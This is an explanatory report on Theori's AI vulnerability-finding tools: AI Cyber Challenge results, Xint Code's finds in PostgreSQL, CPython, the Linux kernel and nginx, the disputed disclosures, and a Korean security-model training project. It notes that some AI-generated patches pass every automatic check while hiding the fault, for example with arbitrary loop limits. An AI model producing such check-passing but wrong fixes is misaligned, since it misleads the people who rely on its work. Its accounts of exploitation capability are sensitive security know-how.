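Members of Team Atlanta led this study, and the simple patching agent came from their system. The conclusion that reliability mattered most also favours Team Atlanta, whose system kept running. However, the contest's organisers and members of two other teams co-wrote the study, the scores came from the official database, and the study reports Team Atlanta's own failures.

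The experiment also showed that a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Two experts read the patches that had passed and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the simple agent's 57. Some patches stopped an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit on repetitions, without correcting the cause. One for the Java library Commons Compress rewrote links inside archives when it should only have rejected dangerous ones. In the contest, 16% of the patches submitted by Team Atlanta and 21% of those submitted by Trail of Bits were wrong.

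### What language models added, and what nobody solved

The finalists found 22 flaws that the researchers' fuzzers had missed, 14 of them in Java. Fifteen were in delta mode, where a model can read the change and work out an input that triggers the flaw. Triggering others required a valid PDF or spreadsheet, or an input that was still dangerous after the program decoded or decompressed it. A model can learn such formats from the source code.

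Theori, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain all found flaws of this kind with little more than basic fuzzing and language models. This is strong evidence that the models made these discoveries possible, although nobody has tested the systems with individual parts switched off.

The systems also missed flaws that plain fuzzing could find, often for mundane reasons. One flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some systems ran it only once and discarded a valid PoV. In shadowsocks, five overflows in one function differed only in their line numbers, and some systems treated them as a single flaw.

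Both the finalists and the researchers' fuzzers missed a few flaws. Two in curl, a tool for transferring data, required inputs encrypted or encoded in several steps, and the models' errors added up across those steps. In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, six flaws that caused endless loops or used up memory shared one harness, and the easiest of them kept stopping the fuzzers before they reached the others. No finalist or test agent patched any of seven Java flaws. Four of those caused endless loops, which leave little trace of where the fault lies.

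### Real flaws

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA reported 18, six in C and 12 in Java, and said that one had been found and fixed independently by the project's maintainers. The systems had patched 11, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in 10 projects, 12 of them patched. Neither source explains the difference, but 25 is probably the better figure because the later study used the complete contest database, while DARPA made its announcement when disclosure was still under way.

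Every finalist found at least one real flaw. Team Atlanta found the most overall and says it found six, three in C and three in Java. Carney named Theori as the team that found the most in Java. If neither team tied for its award, this suggests that RoboDuck found four or five flaws in Java.

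## What have Theori's AI products found since the contest?

Since the contest, Theori's tools have found serious flaws in the Linux kernel, the web server nginx, Apple and Android devices, and three widely used databases. The makers of most of these products have confirmed the flaws by fixing them. The AI did much more of the work on some finds than on others, and Theori's advertising tends to obscure this difference.

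### The products

Xint, which Theori first tested in 2024, attacks a running web application from outside, as a hired hacker would. Xint Pulse, launched in July 2026, offers the same test for one application at a time without an annual contract, and includes up to three free rechecks after the customer makes repairs, according to ZDNet Korea. Another product, αprism, protects applications built on language models. Xint Code, which Theori announced in December 2025 and put on sale in March 2026, reads source code and has made most of the publicised finds.

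Like RoboDuck, Xint Code uses language models to read the code and later stages to discard false alarms. But it needs no harness, and it also accepts configuration files and compiled programs. Theori says it can process millions of lines of code in less than 12 hours, according to Help Net Security's *Theori brings Xint Code to market for large-scale AI code security analysis*.

RoboDuck had to produce an input that crashed the program, whereas Xint Code writes a report for people to read, with a severity rating, steps to reproduce the flaw and a suggested fix. It can therefore cover flaws that never cause a crash, such as an online shop accepting negative quantities. But without a crash to prove that a finding is real, somebody has to confirm the important ones. Theori has also become more cautious about automatic repair. In August 2026, Xint argued on its blog that security engineers should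 stay involved in fixing flaws.

### Databases, Python and phones

Xint Code debuted at ZeroDay Cloud 2025, a hacking contest that accepted only flaws that let an attacker run code on widely used open-source software in its default configuration. *Announcing Xint Code* (Leano, 2025) reports that the tool found one such flaw in each of Redis, PostgreSQL and MariaDB, and that Theori swept the database category. Theori's staff gave the tool each project's complete code and did not intervene in the analysis. They then demonstrated the flaw listed first in each report.

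Leano writes that the tool beat every human team with "zero human intervention". That describes the search, but Theori's own hackers presumably did the demonstrations. The PostgreSQL flaw is probably the one that Theori described in a research report in March 2026. The flaw let attackers steal data and run their own code, and it had gone unnoticed for more than two decades.

In April 2026, Xint Code found a critical flaw in CPython, the standard version of the Python programming language. It is listed as CVE-2026-6100 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Xint says finding, assessing and fixing it took less than 45 minutes of human work. Between May and August, Theori also announced three flaws in Android, which Google has patched, and four in Apple's operating systems. One of the Apple flaws has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Apple has patched at least the first two.

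### Copy Fail

The find that drew the most criticism was Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the Linux kernel that let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of the machine. Theori's exploit, a 732-byte program, worked unchanged on all four Linux distributions the company tested. The flaw could also let an attacker break out of a container, which cloud companies use to keep programs apart on a shared machine. It arose from three kernel changes, made in 2011, 2015 and 2017, that were each reasonable on their own.

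*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) describes the discovery as AI-assisted and credits the original insight to Theori researcher Taeyang Lee. Lee had already studied how ordinary programs can reach the kernel's encryption code. He noticed that data from read-only files could end up there, and suspected that few people had looked for flaws of this kind. Theori's staff put this observation into a short prompt and asked Xint Code to examine all the encryption code that an ordinary program could reach. The scan took about an hour. Copy Fail was the most serious flaw it found, and it also found another that let a user gain extra privileges.

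Lee's hint gave Xint Code a crucial part of the answer, so the scan does not show that the tool would have found Copy Fail without him. Xint Code still had to find which of the kernel's many encryption routines misused the data, and it did so far faster than a person could have. But CyberScoop reported that Xint had discovered the flaw, in a sentence that did not mention Lee.

Copy Fail would also have been a poor fit for the AI Cyber Challenge, because it makes the system behave incorrectly without crashing it.

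### An exploit before the patches

Theori reported Copy Fail to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. The developers added a fix to the main version of the kernel on 1 April and released it for the two newest series on 11 April. Theori published a full description and the exploit on 29 April.

Many distributions use older kernel series, which had no fix yet. Sam James, a developer of the Gentoo distribution, pointed this out the same day in *CVE-2026-31431* (James, 2026), posted to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. He added that the stopgap then circulating, disabling part of the kernel, reportedly did not work on some common business systems.

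The next day, in *CopyFail was not disclosed to Gentoo developer*, James (2026) replied to a reader who had counted five long-term kernel series without the fix. He explained that the kernel team does not warn distributions about flaws, and his explanation spread under the title *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions*. The person who reports a flaw can warn them through the linux-distros mailing list, but Theori had not done so.

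CyberScoop reported that the major distributions had issued patches before Theori went public, but the security company Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* states that some had not yet shipped updates. Tenable's version fits the mailing list better. It also fits Theori's own demonstration, in which the Red Hat and SUSE systems ran kernel 6.12, one of the series on the reader's list. The US cybersecurity agency CISA soon added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used.

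Pak replied on X that Theori had given the kernel team a working exploit with its report. He said the company had "since learned" that such details do not automatically reach the distributions. James (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, took this as proof that the kernel team had known from the start how serious the flaw was. James also criticised the team that assigns CVE numbers for the kernel. On 25 April, that team had rated Copy Fail's severity 7.8 out of 10, with an explanation that missed the real danger, although a public message from March had already hinted at it.

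Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, defended the process in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (Greg KH, 2026). He wrote that the security team's only job is to fix bugs and get the fixes into public releases, and that the CVE team is a separate group of volunteers that does not coordinate with it. He discourages people from contacting linux-distros, which he thinks causes more problems than it is worth. He was replying to Emily Shepherd, who blamed both sides. She was frustrated with Theori for what she called a "pretty disastrous disclosure all round", but thought such an opaque process was bound to produce one eventually.

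The process explains why the distributions heard nothing from the kernel team, but Theori itself chose when to publish and whether to include the exploit. It had four weeks after the fix was made to check whether distributions had shipped the fix. Pak and his co-founder, Andrew Wesie, discussed the decision on a podcast in May. *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways* (Wilson, 2026), the summary of the episode, acknowledges that "mistakes were made and lessons learned".

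### Five flaws in nginx

On 18 November 2026, F5, the company behind nginx, fixed five flaws that Theori calls NGINX2Root. All five could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Nginx serves about 225 million websites. The worst of the flaws, CVE-2026-123007, had been in nginx since 2015.

Leano (2026) reports in *Disclosing an Internet Breaker* that two Theori researchers, Soomin Shin and Joohyun Park, found one of the flaws in mid-September using AI tooling they had built. Theori's engineers turned the researchers' approach into a general feature of Xint. To test it, their colleague Tim Becker ran Xint on a section of nginx with about 50,000 lines of code, and within 90 minutes it reported the other four flaws. Becker gave the output to a language model, which in less than ten minutes wrote a basic demonstration of each. Over the next few days, researchers developed these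 into working exploits and combined one with a Linux flaw to take over the whole machine.

The search for those four flaws is the best public evidence of what Xint can do alone. Xint needed no hint like Lee's, and experts had examined nginx for years. But a person chose the section of code, and the new feature came from studying a flaw in nginx itself, so the test was probably easier than scanning unfamiliar software.

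F5 credited every team that had reported a flaw independently, which caused confusion about who had found what. It credited only Theori for three of the five flaws: CVE-2026-121810, CVE-2026-123634 and CVE-2026-113425. The security company Wiz also found the other two, and *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in NGINX* (Ohfeld and Schwartz, 2026) names Rapid7, Ikotas Labs and Metnir as further independent discoverers.

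Theori reported all five flaws on 16 October. Wiz reported one of the shared flaws, CVE-2026-123633, five days later, and F5 replied that another team had already reported it. That team may have been Theori, but Leano accepts that somebody else may have reported it before both. Theori has a stronger claim to have reported CVE-2026-123007 first, since Wiz reported it only on 16 November, two days before the fix.

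Pak told Otto in *It's NGINX's turn to cause vulnpocalypse headaches* (2026) that others had used AI to look for bugs in nginx but "none found this critical bug". This is wrong if he meant CVE-2026-123007, because Wiz's AI system, Atlas, also found it.

Leano's timeline dates the discovery of all five flaws to 11 October, but his text dates the first to mid-September. If the text is right, Theori waited about a month before reporting a flaw that could give attackers control of web servers.

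The rest of the process went better than it had with Copy Fail. Theori sent its reports through HackerOne, a service that passes them on to software makers, but they took 11 days to reach nginx's developers. Theori checked the developers' patches on 10 November, and the details came out on the day of the fix. Even so, website operators had no time to update before exploits became public. In Theori's survey, 98.9% of the nearly 12 million nginx servers whose version it could identify were running an affected release. That figure overstates the danger, because some of these servers may have had the vulnerable features switched off or received a fix without a new version number.

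The worst flaw is also hard to exploit. Rapid7's attack works only on certain processors and needs about 128 gigabytes of traffic, which takes 17 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. *Critical remote code execution flaws found in Nginx web server* (Jones, 2026) reported on the fixes a day later, when F5 had seen no sign of attacks.

Several teams found the same flaws within weeks of each other, after apparently nobody had found them for years. Ohfeld and Schwartz attribute this to AI models getting better at following complicated interactions in code, and point out that attackers benefit too. A company that finds a flaw with AI can no longer assume it has months before someone else finds it, so slow reporting and patching have become more dangerous.

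### Does the system matter more than the model?

Theori's main argument for its product is that a good system around a language model matters more than having the best model. It argued this in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that only about 40 organisations could use. In *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System*, Becker and Martin (2026) report that Xint Code found the flaws Anthropic had showcased in FreeBSD, OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Firecracker, using models that anyone could buy, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Becker is the researcher who later ran the nginx scan, and Martin is Theori's head of product.

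The results show that the publicly available models could find these flaws with Xint Code's help. Becker and Martin did not run the same models without Xint Code, for instance with the simple setup that Anthropic used, so it is unclear how much the system contributed. They also did not compare different models within Xint Code.

The task was also easier than the one Mythos faced, because Becker and Martin scanned only the parts of each project where Anthropic had already found flaws. They criticise Aisle, a startup that had shown eight models the vulnerable functions and asked whether they contained a flaw. The hard part, they argue, is finding the right code among millions of lines. Their own scan of OpenBSD covered about 29,000 lines, which is a much fairer test than a single function but still leaves out much of the search. They say that Anthropic had also limited its scans to parts of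 each project, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe Mythos as having searched hundreds of files across the FreeBSD kernel.

Xint Code also reported 12 flaws that Anthropic had not made public. These are better evidence because nobody could have steered the tool towards a known answer, but the maintainers had not yet confirmed them when the paper appeared. Theori published digital fingerprints of its reports, which can later prove that it had written them by April but not that the flaws are real. The paper's summary lists 11 of the flaws as high severity and one as medium, while its detailed list has nine as high and three as medium. The paper gives no count of false alarms, although it describes filtering them out as one of the system's main jobs.

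Some of the paper's own evidence favours the model. When Anthropic tested its models on turning Firefox flaws into working exploits, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times. Becker and Martin call this gap "staggering". Xint Code's results do not narrow the gap, because the paper is about finding flaws rather than exploiting them, and Theori's staff confirmed the findings by hand.

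The nginx discoveries are mixed evidence for the strength of Theori's system. Wiz found two of the same flaws with a different system, which suggests that better models explain much of the success. Three flaws appeared only in Theori's reports, which might be because its system is better, or because of luck or where each team looked. Running Xint on the same code without its new feature would have tested more directly whether the feature helped.

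Theori sells the system whose importance the paper tries to prove, and the company's argument has since changed. In April, Becker and Martin objected to rivals who called AI bug-finding a commodity. By September, Xint's blog called bug discovery "nearly commoditized" and argued that customers needed a platform to check the findings and get them fixed.

### Work for two governments

Theori has kept working with DARPA since the contest. It takes part in a DARPA programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in open-source software, according to *티오리 모의해킹 '진트', 미 DARPA ‘애플리케이션 보안 연구' 수행* (방, 2026). In May 2026, Xint wrote about CVE-2026-31789, a flaw in open-source infrastructure, which it presents as a result of its work with DARPA.

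In the autumn, DARPA chose Theori to study messaging apps used across the US Defense Department. Xint will examine open-source and in-house apps, including compiled programs whose source code is unavailable. While preparing its proposal, Theori ran Xint on the Android version of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Within an hour, Xint found three flaws that could crash the app, which Signal's developers fixed in version 8.11. Such crashes are a nuisance but do not expose messages. Pak argues for the project on the grounds that experts examine the encryption in such apps closely but often neglect the code around it.

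Naver Cloud leads the consortium behind the South Korean security model that Theori is helping to train. The consortium has 33 members from industry, universities and public bodies. The government is lending it 256 Nvidia B200 chips for ten months, and the goal is a model with about 700 billion parameters, as 박 reported. Theori is building the software that lets the model use security tools and the environments in which the model trains.

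A program checks the model's solutions to its training problems, so the model earns a reward only when an attack works. Pak said the model learns little from problems that are too easy or too hard. Theori therefore measures how often the model solves each problem and picks those it solves some of the time. Some problems come with source code, but in the hardest the model starts with no information. Theori keeps separate problems for testing, and expects the model to solve them consistently and to handle systems it has not seen. The government plans to assess progress every five months and wants to release the finished model as open source.
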